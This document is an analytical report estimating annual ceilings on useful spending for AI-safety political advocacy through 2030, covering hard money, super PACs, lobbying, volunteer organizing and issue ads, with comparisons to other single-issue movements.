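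80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says success in grantmaking depends on judging people and projects. In politics, a grantmaker has to judge whether a candidate appeals to local voters, whether an endorsement will lose the candidate support, and whether an operative's account of a past win is true. Someone excellent at choosing research projects may have no way to judge these things. Coefficient was recruiting for AI policy roles in Washington in the summer of 2026, which may help.

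### A simple growth calculation

If a field starts with *N* staff, grows by a fraction *g* each year, and spends *c* dollars per person, its annual spending after *t* years is

*c* × *N* × (1 + *g*)*ᵗ*

The number of advocates in late 2026 is uncertain, but if it has grown at a rate of doubling each year from the 56 counted in 2025, there are now about 150. ARI's 501(c)(4) reported eight employees and $2.59 million in expenses for 2024, or $324,000 per employee. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* budgets $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff at a research group, or $317,000 each. The calculation uses $350,000 per employee to allow for some rise in pay. This covers salaries, rent, travel and outside firms, but not large advertising campaigns.

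| Yearly growth | Staff and annual spending, late 2027 | Staff and annual spending, late 2028 | Time to reach $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 188, $66 million | 234, $82 million | 13 years |
| 50% | 225, $79 million | 338, $118 million | 7 years |
| 100% | 300, $105 million | 600, $210 million | 4 years |

All three paths start at about $53 million a year. Starting with 100 advocates instead of 150 would lower every figure by a third. If growth is 50 percent or more, it would delay reaching $1 billion by less than two years.

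ARI has grown at about the fastest of these rates. Its 501(c)(4) spent about $23,000 in 2023 and had eight employees the next year. By October 2026 the team page listed 37 people, excluding the non-resident fellow, which implies that staff roughly doubled each year. ARI's linked charity spent another $954,332 in 2024, according to Siviq, and may have had employees not counted among the eight. If it had four such employees, ARI's staff grew by about 85 percent a year.

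Other small groups have grown or planned to grow even faster. Encode went from three full-time employees to ten in about a year. The AI Policy Institute spent $1.12 million of charitable money in 2025 and planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026, although it was still raising the money.

Sustained doubling will be harder for the whole field than for a single group, because a group can hire from others in the field, which adds nobody to the total. One of ARI's communications managers, for example, came from the Alliance for Secure AI. If a group doubles each year and nobody leaves, half its staff at any time have been there for less than a year. At 50 percent growth, a third have. Muehlhauser describes the same difficulty in grantmaking, where Coefficient can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

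Groups also can't safely hire people on the basis of money that may not arrive. At the end of 2024, ARI's 501(c)(4) had $3.5 million in assets, but $3.1 million of that was pledges and grants it had not yet received. Its cash and savings were about $265,000, enough for five weeks at that year's average rate of spending. A three-year commitment would let such a group hire senior people who won't leave a secure job for a one-year grant.

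### One strategy or many

The calculation assumes that every new hire adds about the same value. Leicht disputes this in *The Flood*, published in July 2026. He argues that a few organizations tied to one political strategy can't use the coming money well, however many people they hire. He wants donors to start varied groups, "an AI safety PAC in every backyard," before the new wealth arrives.

His main example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and ARI ran ads against Trahan that attacked the override without discussing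 the safety rules.

Leicht thinks the groups had defensible reasons. They expected a better deal as the public became more worried, and they belonged to a broad coalition of unions, child safety groups and populists that would never have accepted this one. He liked the draft and admits that this biases him, but he worries that other members of Congress who care about AI safety and disagree with the coalition on state laws might now expect attack ads instead of support.

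More varied groups could speak to more politicians. A Republican who wants strict security at AI companies may not talk to a group with roots in the Democratic Party, and a left-wing populist may refuse to talk to one with ties to Anthropic. Some donors want the most advanced models kept inside the companies, some want companies to release them gradually in public view, and others want the government to take over the companies. If no available group holds any of these views, these donors have to fund a second-best position.

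Leicht also expects separate groups to attract less opposition. Opponents can easily raise money against one recognizable cluster of donors and organizations, and a problem at its centre affects every group attached to it. For example, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The criticism applied to the whole network because all its committees drew on the same 501(c)(4).

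The case for concentrating money is that political power depends on acting together. One large committee can credibly promise to defend a legislator, while ten small ones may each hope that another will pay. On this view, Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology and can't win without unions and child safety groups, so a donor should either back that coalition or spend the money elsewhere. Each new group also needs a director, a lawyer and a lobbyist, and there may not be enough good people to staff ten groups.

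Leicht answers that this overrates what extra money can do in a hard-fought election, and cites the failure to elect Bores. He thinks money is best spent persuading politicians to care about AI, by giving them a message that suits their party and enough support to keep using it. Once a group has won over a presidential candidate and a handful of legislators, more money mostly goes into contests that are very hard to win. He would therefore try to win a few supporters in every political camp before spending heavily to elect more in one.

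The argument fits the evidence on lobbying, where the first few meetings achieve the most. It also fits the Senate, where one Democratic coalition can't supply the Republican votes needed. But how different the organizations are matters more than how many there are. The safety side already had several committees in New York's 12th District, and they all backed the same candidate. Ten super PACs with the same donors, consultants and targets would do little to broaden the movement.

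Leicht also accepts too easily that varied groups may work against each other. If one spends $5 million supporting a bill like the Trahan–Obernolte draft and another spends $5 million opposing it, the field has spent $10 million and may have changed nothing. He considers such fights worth having because nobody yet knows which policy is best. That makes sense for modest sums spent on drafting and testing ideas, but much less sense for ads. Donors would also have to accept less control, because he finds that good operatives will take advice on policy but choose their own tactics.

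### Organizing volunteers

Humans in Control is the clearest attempt to build a volunteer base for AI safety. It is organizing in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, and wants the next president to act on AI safeguards in early 2029. It describes a "snowflake" model in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. In August 2026 it replaced its founder with Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, because the next stage needed someone who had built a large grassroots organization.

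How much money this model can use depends on whether teams keep working after paid staff move on. Suppose an organizer can support ten teams at a time and needs six months to establish them. Forty organizers could then set up 400 teams in the first half of 2027. If those teams can run themselves, the organizers can start 400 more every six months and reach 1,200 by the middle of 2028. If the teams collapse without help, the number stays at 400 unless a donor pays for more organizers.

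Humans in Control thinks it's too early to know which will happen. People have been willing to join its teams and give presentations, but the group has not yet shown that they will stay involved without close supervision. The experience of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is only slightly informative. CAIP laid off most of its staff when it ran out of money in June 2025. Its volunteer Policy Advocacy Network is still running, but with support from a small reserve that CAIP kept.

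The Philadelphia canvassing and Michigan phone-call experiments are better evidence that organized people can influence politics during a campaign, but neither tested whether those people kept working after it ended. A donor could test this cheaply in 2027 by withdrawing staff from randomly chosen teams and, six months later, comparing their activity with that of teams that kept their staff.

Humans in Control accepts money from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Encode also refuses money from executives at these companies. These rules help the groups answer the charge that they work for Anthropic, but they also mean the groups can't use the founders' billions to grow.

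### What early funding can do before the 2028 primaries

The first presidential primaries will probably be in early 2028, and House primaries begin that March. A group that waits for Anthropic employees to sell their shares in spring 2027 would have less than a year to hire staff, meet candidates and test its messages. ARI had only eight employees in 2024, its first year of substantial spending.

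Existing funders could start sooner. If they seeded ten groups in January 2027 and each grew as quickly as ARI did at first, the groups would have about 80 staff by the end of the year and cost about $26 million. That would be a large addition to a field of 150, and Coefficient could easily afford it. Finding ten directors whom politicians trust would be much harder than finding the money, so three or four strong groups may be more realistic.

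Leicht suggests that future donors announce now what they would support, so operatives and candidates can plan around the money. Such promises are risky when the donor's wealth depends on one company's shares. In 2022, people left their jobs to start AI safety projects with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune vanished within months. A funder that already holds cash could guarantee the first two years of salaries and let the new donors take over later.

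The midterms have also made some good people easier to hire, since many aides to the outgoing Republican chairs will need new jobs. Safety groups need these aides' experience, and presidential campaigns will soon compete for it. But a senior Senate aide hired in January 2027 can't lobby the Senate until January 2028 because of the one-year lobbying ban. In the meantime, the aide can draft bills, advise on strategy and introduce the group to Republicans outside Congress.

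## Estimating annual ceilings on useful spending

The annual ceilings below are this report's own estimates, and several of the inputs are guesses. The estimates are based on how much money each channel can use, with the budgets of established single-issue groups as a rough check on the total.

### Turning two-year totals into annual figures

The estimates put 5 percent of two-year super PAC spending in the odd-numbered year and 95 percent in the election year, because voters will have forgotten the earlier ads by election day. On that split, a network with $80 million for the 2028 races would spend $4 million in 2027 and $76 million in 2028. The split is based on 2025, when about a fifth of the political ads that aired concerned the midterms. A fifth of the $1.86 billion that Greenwood reports for that year is about 6 percent of what advertisers spent on House and Senate races over the whole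 cycle.

Hard money is useful earlier because strong early fundraising helps a candidate win endorsements. But many candidates don't enter a race until late in the odd year, so the estimates put only a third of hard money in that year. Lobbying and organizing don't need to be converted to annual figures, since groups already budget for them by the year.

### What AI company staff gave in 2026

The amount of hard money available depends on how many people are willing to give. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, so there were only about 70 of them. Three gave about $285,000 in total, nearly a third of the money. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000.

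Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, lists about $780,000 from Anthropic staff to seven candidates by mid-October. This is less than the March total because the tracker follows only selected recipients and so covers fewer candidates. Two candidates appear in both counts: Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator who led the work on the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in San Francisco. Their combined receipts from Anthropic staff rose from about $296,000 to $465,000. Adding that increase to the March total gives at least $1.05 million. If gifts to other candidates grew at the same rate, the total was about $1.4 million.

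Most of these donors gave close to the legal limit. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 by June, an average of about $5,600 each against a limit of $7,000. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores another $86,000, and 17 gave Wiener $93,000. Google's staff gave $274,451 to the candidates Transformer tracks, though some of that was probably ordinary party giving. Together, employees of the three companies gave roughly $2 million in hard money.

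Anthropic's staff gave far more to super PACs, about $4.1 million. Six gifts to Public First's super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, made up $3.15 million of this. A few rich employees can therefore fund a super PAC, but raising a lot of hard money takes hundreds of donors.

The company's own political committee, AnthroPAC, adds little. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees may each voluntarily give it up to $5,000 a year. If all 5,300 employees gave the maximum, it would have $26.5 million a year. But an established company PAC may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, so giving the maximum to one candidate in each of 470 contests, for both the primary and the general election, would cost $4.7 million per cycle. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* shows that the PAC raised $403,937 by mid-October and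 gave $198,250 to 81 candidates from both parties, an average of about $2,450. Such small, widely spread gifts look like an effort to gain access for the company, so the estimates leave them out.

### How much hard money could be useful

Candidates who lose the primary have to return the $3,500 that a donor gave for the general election, and those who win the primary in a safe seat don't need it. If about ten of the 16 contests worth a safety donor's money are primaries and six are general elections, a donor can usefully give $3,500 to each candidate in the first group and $7,000 to each in the second. That comes to $77,000 per cycle, or about $4,800 per candidate.

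The central estimate assumes 1,000 donors who each support five candidates:

1,000 × 5 × $4,800 = $24 million per cycle

That is about 12 times what the three companies' staff gave in 2026, but it is only $1.5 million per candidate, which a House campaign could easily use. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its charitable donation programme, so 1,000 donors across the AI companies and safety organizations seems possible once employees can sell shares. The low estimate assumes 300 donors who each give to three candidates, and the high estimate assumes 2,500 donors who each give to eight.

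The supply of hard money will probably run out before more of it stops being useful. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded with hard money first and super PAC support second. Staff at Google and SpaceX gave millions in hard money during the 2024 general election, though both companies have far more employees and the staff's donations were less focused on one issue.

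### How much super PAC money one race can use

Let *V* be the amount of money that would do as much good in the best alternative as electing one more AI safety champion. A donor should keep buying ads in a race until the last million dollars raises the chance of winning by only 1/*V*, with *V* in millions. In a tied race, that happens when spending of *x* million dollars satisfies

*V* × (*k*/*σ*) × *φ*(*kx*/*σ*) = 1

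where *k* is the number of points by which $1 million moves the margin, *σ* is the uncertainty in the result, and *φ* is the height of the bell curve. At the average super PAC price of $1.9 million, a lead of 1,000 ads moves a House race's margin by about 1.6 points, so *k* is 0.84. The calculation uses a *σ* of 8 points because House races, especially primaries, are hard to predict.

Opponents can also respond. At the two rates estimated for the New York race, 29 and 65 cents for each extra dollar, *k* falls to 71 and 35 percent of its original value. The useful amount of super PAC spending in one tied House race is then:

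| Value of one champion (*V*) | No response | Opponents add 29 cents per dollar | Opponents add 65 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $35 million | $8.3 million | $3.9 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $11.6 million | $12.0 million | $0 |
| $100 million | $16.1 million | $19.8 million | $23.8 million |

The most important estimates are the ones where useful spending is zero. The first $1.9 million raises the chance of winning by about eight percentage points, or $240,000 per point, so even the first ad isn't worth its cost to a donor who values a champion at less than about $24 million. As that value rises above $24 million, useful spending grows quickly at first and then slowly, because the candidate becomes likely to win without more spending.

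If opponents respond, some races are no longer worth entering. A donor who values the seat enough to enter anyway may need to spend more, because the same lead takes more money to build. The figures above $10 million are probably too high, however, because ads are likely to lose some of their effect in so small an electorate.

These results assume average ad prices. A race in a small media market can be a good use of money at a *V* of $20 million, while one that relies on New York broadcast stations may not be worth funding even at a *V* of $100 million.

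The central estimate uses $4 million per House race, the result for a *V* of $35 million and a 29-cent response. It also fits the estimate that a few million dollars in streaming ads would reach almost everyone who can be reached in a House primary. In Senate races, ads move the vote less but polls make the result easier to predict, and these two differences cancel out. If a senator is worth $100 million, the table gives about $20 million per race. Fifteen House races and one Senate race therefore come to $80 million per cycle.

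*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. That is less than half of the central estimate of the ceiling for hard money and super PACs combined, which is $104 million. But safety committees spent about $19 million on Bores's House race in New York, almost five times the estimated ceiling for a House race.

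### The presidential race

Presidential campaigns spend so much that a new donor can easily go unnoticed, but donors can gain influence more cheaply in the primaries. Iowa, New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina, which have usually voted early, have about 10 million adults. At $60 per thousand impressions, showing each of them ten ads would cost $6 million. Bird and Peress's estimates for positive ads imply that this would raise a candidate's vote share by two or three points.

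The central estimate includes $12 million for one candidate in each party and $8 million for later states. The high estimate adds $100 million for the general election, in case one nominee supports strong safeguards and the other opposes them. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated a cost of $365 per vote. At that rate, $100 million would gain about 274,000 votes, enough to matter in a few close states, though ads have become more expensive since then.

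Briefing candidates on AI costs far less than advertising for them. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is already hiring for this work. Safety groups' congressional lobbying staff could also brief every serious candidate, so the estimate includes no separate budget for briefings.

### The ceilings by channel

The table gives low, central and high estimates in millions of dollars, with 2030 as the midterm year:

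| Channel | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money | 1 / 8 / 32 | 3 / 16 / 64 | 3 / 16 / 64 |
| Super PACs in congressional races | 1 / 4 / 14 | 15 / 76 / 266 | 15 / 76 / 266 |
| Presidential race | – | 6 / 20 / 120 | – |
| Lobbying | 12 / 25 / 30 | 15 / 35 / 70 | 15 / 35 / 70 |
| Organizing and communications | 20 / 28 / 33 | 24 / 44 / 56 | 24 / 44 / 56 |
| Issue advertising and films | 5 / 32 / 94 | 5 / 32 / 94 | 5 / 32 / 94 |
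| **Federal total** | **39 / 97 / 203** | **68 / 223 / 670** | **62 / 203 / 550** |
| State and foreign politics (not in total) | 5 / 20 / 60 | 5 / 20 / 60 | 10 / 40 / 120 |

The federal estimates rest on these assumptions:

| Channel | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money | 300 donors, 3 candidates each | 1,000 donors, 5 candidates each | 2,500 donors, 8 candidates each |
| Super PACs | 8 races at $2 million | 15 House races at $4 million, 1 Senate race at $20 million | 30 House races at $8 million, 2 Senate races at $20 million |
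| Presidential race | Early-state ads for one candidate | One candidate in each party, plus later states | The same, plus $100 million in the general election |
| Lobbying | A smaller team focused on the 35 key legislators | The full $35 million team by 2028 | Separate conservative and progressive teams by 2028 |
| Organizing and communications | 100 advocates now, growing 25% a year | 150 now, growing 50% a year | 150 now, doubling each year |
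| Issue advertising and films | One film | One six-week ad campaign and two films | Two campaigns and ten films |

Lobbying, organizing and communications share a hiring limit because they draw on the same pool of advocates. The estimates multiply the average staff for each year, taken from the growth calculation, by $350,000 per person, and assume that a fifth of the staff work on state bills. In the central case, that leaves $53 million for federal work in 2027 and $79 million in 2028. The estimates allocate as much of this to lobbying as it can use, and the rest to organizing and communications. The 2030 figures assume no further growth, because legislators won't have more time for meetings and nobody yet knows whether volunteer teams last.

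The range for issue advertising is wide because the measured effects of such ads fade quickly. The central estimate includes $22 million for a six-week campaign in ten senators' home states, and the low estimate includes no campaign. Anthropic has already given Public First Action $40 million that it can't spend on elections, which is more than the central estimate for a year of ads and films. The group can also use that money for lobbying and organizing, which may now be the better choice.

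If 2029 resembles 2027 but with the staff of 2028, the central estimates average about $160 million a year from 2027 to 2030, with low and high averages of about $55 million and $420 million. The assumptions are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high, so the true figure is probably closer to the centre than to either end. But the errors won't fully cancel out, because a donor who overestimates the value of one legislator will overspend on several channels.

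The totals exclude a reserve for defending legislators, which could usefully hold about $33 million but which donors would have to fill only once. The 2030 estimate also doesn't account for any success in 2028. If safety donors had already helped elect several champions, another would be worth less, and fewer races would justify the cost.

### State and foreign politics

The figures for state and foreign politics are weaker guesses. State contests look promising because ads move more votes in races for lower offices, and state legislators have passed AI laws while Congress has not. Most states elect their governors in midterm years, so the state estimate doubles in 2030, a midterm year.

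AI company employees have shown some interest in these races. A dozen Anthropic employees gave Xavier Becerra $470,000 in the last weeks of California's 2026 primary for governor (Paviour, *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra*). They gave about $39,000 each, far more than federal law lets a donor give one candidate for Congress. The total is about a third of what all Anthropic employees appear to have given federal candidates in hard money. Employees also made smaller gifts in Massachusetts, where lawmakers were considering AI safety rules (Beale 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

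### What other single-issue efforts spend

Established political groups have had years to find ways to spend money, so their budgets give a rough idea of how much a single issue can use.

The largest gun control group, Everytown for Gun Safety, has a 501(c)(4) arm and a charity. The 501(c)(4) spent $56.5 million in 2024 (ProPublica's *Everytown For Gun Safety Action Fund Inc*), and the charity spent $41.1 million in 2023, according to ProPublica. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has the same structure. Its 501(c)(4) spent $147 million in 2024 (ProPublica's *League Of Conservation Voters Inc*). In 2023, the 501(c)(4) spent $55.7 million on its programmes (2023 *Form 990*), and the charity spent $40.6 million (ProPublica's *League Of Conservation Voters Education Fund*).

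| Effort | Spending | Rough yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: League of Conservation Voters, both arms | See above | $142 million |
| Gun control: Everytown, both arms | See above | $98 million |
| Cryptocurrency: Fairshake | $154.5 million on the 2026 elections | $77 million |
| Pro-Israel: AIPAC | About $87 million raised for the 2024 elections | $43 million |
| Pharmaceuticals: the trade group PhRMA | Federal lobbying only | About $30 million |
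| Gun rights: National Rifle Association | About $54 million on the 2016 elections | $27 million |

These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the last two cover only part of what the groups do, and money that passes between a group's two arms may count twice. Still, they suggest that the leading organization on a major issue spends between $50 million and $150 million a year. The central estimate of $160 million for AI safety is slightly above that range, but it covers a whole movement. The high estimate of $420 million is far above anything in the table.

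Everytown shows what a permanent organization costs. Its 501(c)(4) spent $60.0 million in the midterm year of 2022, according to InfluenceWatch's *Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund*. It received $58.8 million in contributions in 2023 and $55.4 million in the presidential year of 2024, according to Everytown's *EGSAF 2024 Audited Financial Statements* (2026). A similar AI safety organization would need about the same amount every year. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, names Everytown as one of five groups that dominate gun control funding.

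The League's spending follows elections much more closely. The League and its affiliates planned to spend $120 million on the 2024 races, which explains most of the jump from 2023. The central estimates for AI safety rise similarly, from $97 million in 2027 to $223 million in 2028.

The League's budget also casts doubt on the $35 million lobbying team. In 2023 the League spent only $6.8 million on lobbying and holding officials to account, about 12 percent of its programme spending. Other environmental groups lobby too, so the movement's total is higher. But even PhRMA, the drug industry's main trade group, spends only about $30 million a year on federal lobbying, though a single change in drug pricing rules can earn or cost its members billions. AI safety groups would need a good reason to spend more than that.

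None of this proves that the money was useful. Everytown's budget partly reflects what one person, its founder and main funder Michael Bloomberg, chose to give. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun safety law in almost 30 years, but that was weeks after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and nobody can tell how much Everytown's $60 million contributed. Fairshake's failures are easier to see. White reports that cryptocurrency groups spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she went on to win the seat.

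Elon Musk's donations show how quickly politics can take in money, but not whether the spending works. Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz 2026). That is more than the central estimate for AI safety in all of 2028. Republicans then lost about 40 House seats, though they might have lost more without his help.

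These budgets can also understate the ceiling. A group spends what donors give it, and an issue with few rich supporters may have many good uses for money that go unfunded. The AI industry has rich supporters, yet its spending is of the same order. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces $207 million in federal contributions from AI industry sources during the 2026 cycle. About $24 million of it went to Public First's super PACs. The remaining $183 million, or about $91 million a year, includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, which may have had little to do with AI rules.

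### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most. The central estimate for 2028 is $223 million.

| Assumption | Less favourable case | More favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of congressional contests (16) | 8: $185 million | 32: $300 million |
| Opponents' response to each super PAC dollar (29 cents) | 65 cents: $170 million | None: $280 million |
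| Value of one champion ($35 million in the House) | Half: $160 million | Double: $315 million |
| Good done by a dollar in the next-best use | Twice as much: $85 million | Half as much: $430 million |

The calculation caps super PAC money at $10 million per House race. For the last row, it also assumes that the marginal return on every other channel halves when spending doubles, and that hiring can't be faster than in the high case.

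Doubling the number of contests adds only a third to the total, because lobbying, organizing and issue advertising don't depend on close races.

How opponents will respond is hard to predict. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a staff revolt. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the midterms, enough for two or three campaigns like the one against Bores. It can't respond everywhere, so safety donors may face no organized opposition in most House primaries. But a surge of safety money could bring its donors back. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising prompted him to start giving to candidates open to AI safety, and donors on the other side may react the same way.

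The value of one champion matters mainly because the central estimate is close to the point where races stop being worth the money. If *V* falls from $35 million to $30 million, a 29-cent response is enough to rule out an average House race. Tax can also lower *V*. A donor who can deduct charitable gifts can give about 1.5 times as much to a charity as to a super PAC at the same cost. If the best alternative is a charity and the donor hadn't already allowed for the deduction, *V* falls from $35 million to about $23 million. An average House race is then no longer worth super PAC money even if nobody responds, though races in cheap media markets still are.

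A donor's next-best use of the money makes the largest difference to the ceilings because it affects every channel. It also varies most between donors, since only the richest will run out of good research to fund. Even they can save the money for a later year, which limits how far the value of the alternative can fall. A donor who expects better candidates or a decisive bill in 2030 shouldn't accept a very poor return in 2028 just because research can't absorb more money.

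### What a ceiling above $1 billion would require

All the high estimates add up to only $670 million in 2028, the most expensive of the three years. If a dollar spent elsewhere did only a tenth as much good as the central estimate assumes, that change alone would bring the 2028 figure to about $980 million, not quite enough to close the gap. Issue advertising would make up $320 million of the $980 million, although there is little evidence that it works.

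Sustained national advertising is the most likely way for the ceiling to pass $1 billion every year. Showing each adult three ads a week would cost about $1.2 billion a year. This would be worthwhile only if repeated ads caused a lasting rise in concern about AI and Congress responded to it. The available experiments suggest that the effect of ads fades almost immediately, but they didn't test years of steady advertising. A donor could test steady advertising in a few randomly chosen media markets for perhaps 2 percent of the price before paying for the whole country. If concern about AI remained higher there six months after the ads stopped, the case for spending billions would be much stronger.

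A presidential election could also push the ceiling above $1 billion for a single year, but only if the race were close and one nominee supported safeguards that the other would block. At $365 per vote, $1 billion would gain about 2.7 million votes if the last ad worked as well as the first. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's data don't support that assumption, because even the largest ad advantages they observed moved the presidential vote by only about half a point. The parties would also have strong reasons to respond.

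Many small donors could raise the ceiling with less doubt about whether the money would help. If 10,000 people each gave the full $77,000, hard money would total $770 million per cycle. That is nearly $50 million per contest, far more than a House campaign can use, so the number of good candidates would have to grow along with the number of donors.

### What a ceiling below $50 million would require

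The ceiling in an off-year could easily be as low as $39 million, the low estimate for 2027. More than half of that is for organizing and communications staff, most of whom already have jobs.

Without super PACs and the presidential race, the low estimate for 2028 would be $47 million. That would be right for a donor who values a House champion at less than about $24 million, except in the cheapest media markets, or at less than $68 million if opponents added at least 65 cents for each dollar. In either case, the effects of issue advertising would also have to fade as quickly as the experiments suggest, and lobbyists would have to run out of useful meetings well before spending reached $35 million. The League's small lobbying budget is some evidence that they would.

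These conditions are much easier to meet than those for $1 billion. A donor who thinks highly of AI safety research could meet most of them without disputing the evidence on elections. The weakest part of the case is the figure for opponents' response. Sixty-five cents per dollar is the higher estimate from the most heavily contested AI race so far, and most House primaries involve neither Bloomberg nor a second AI network.
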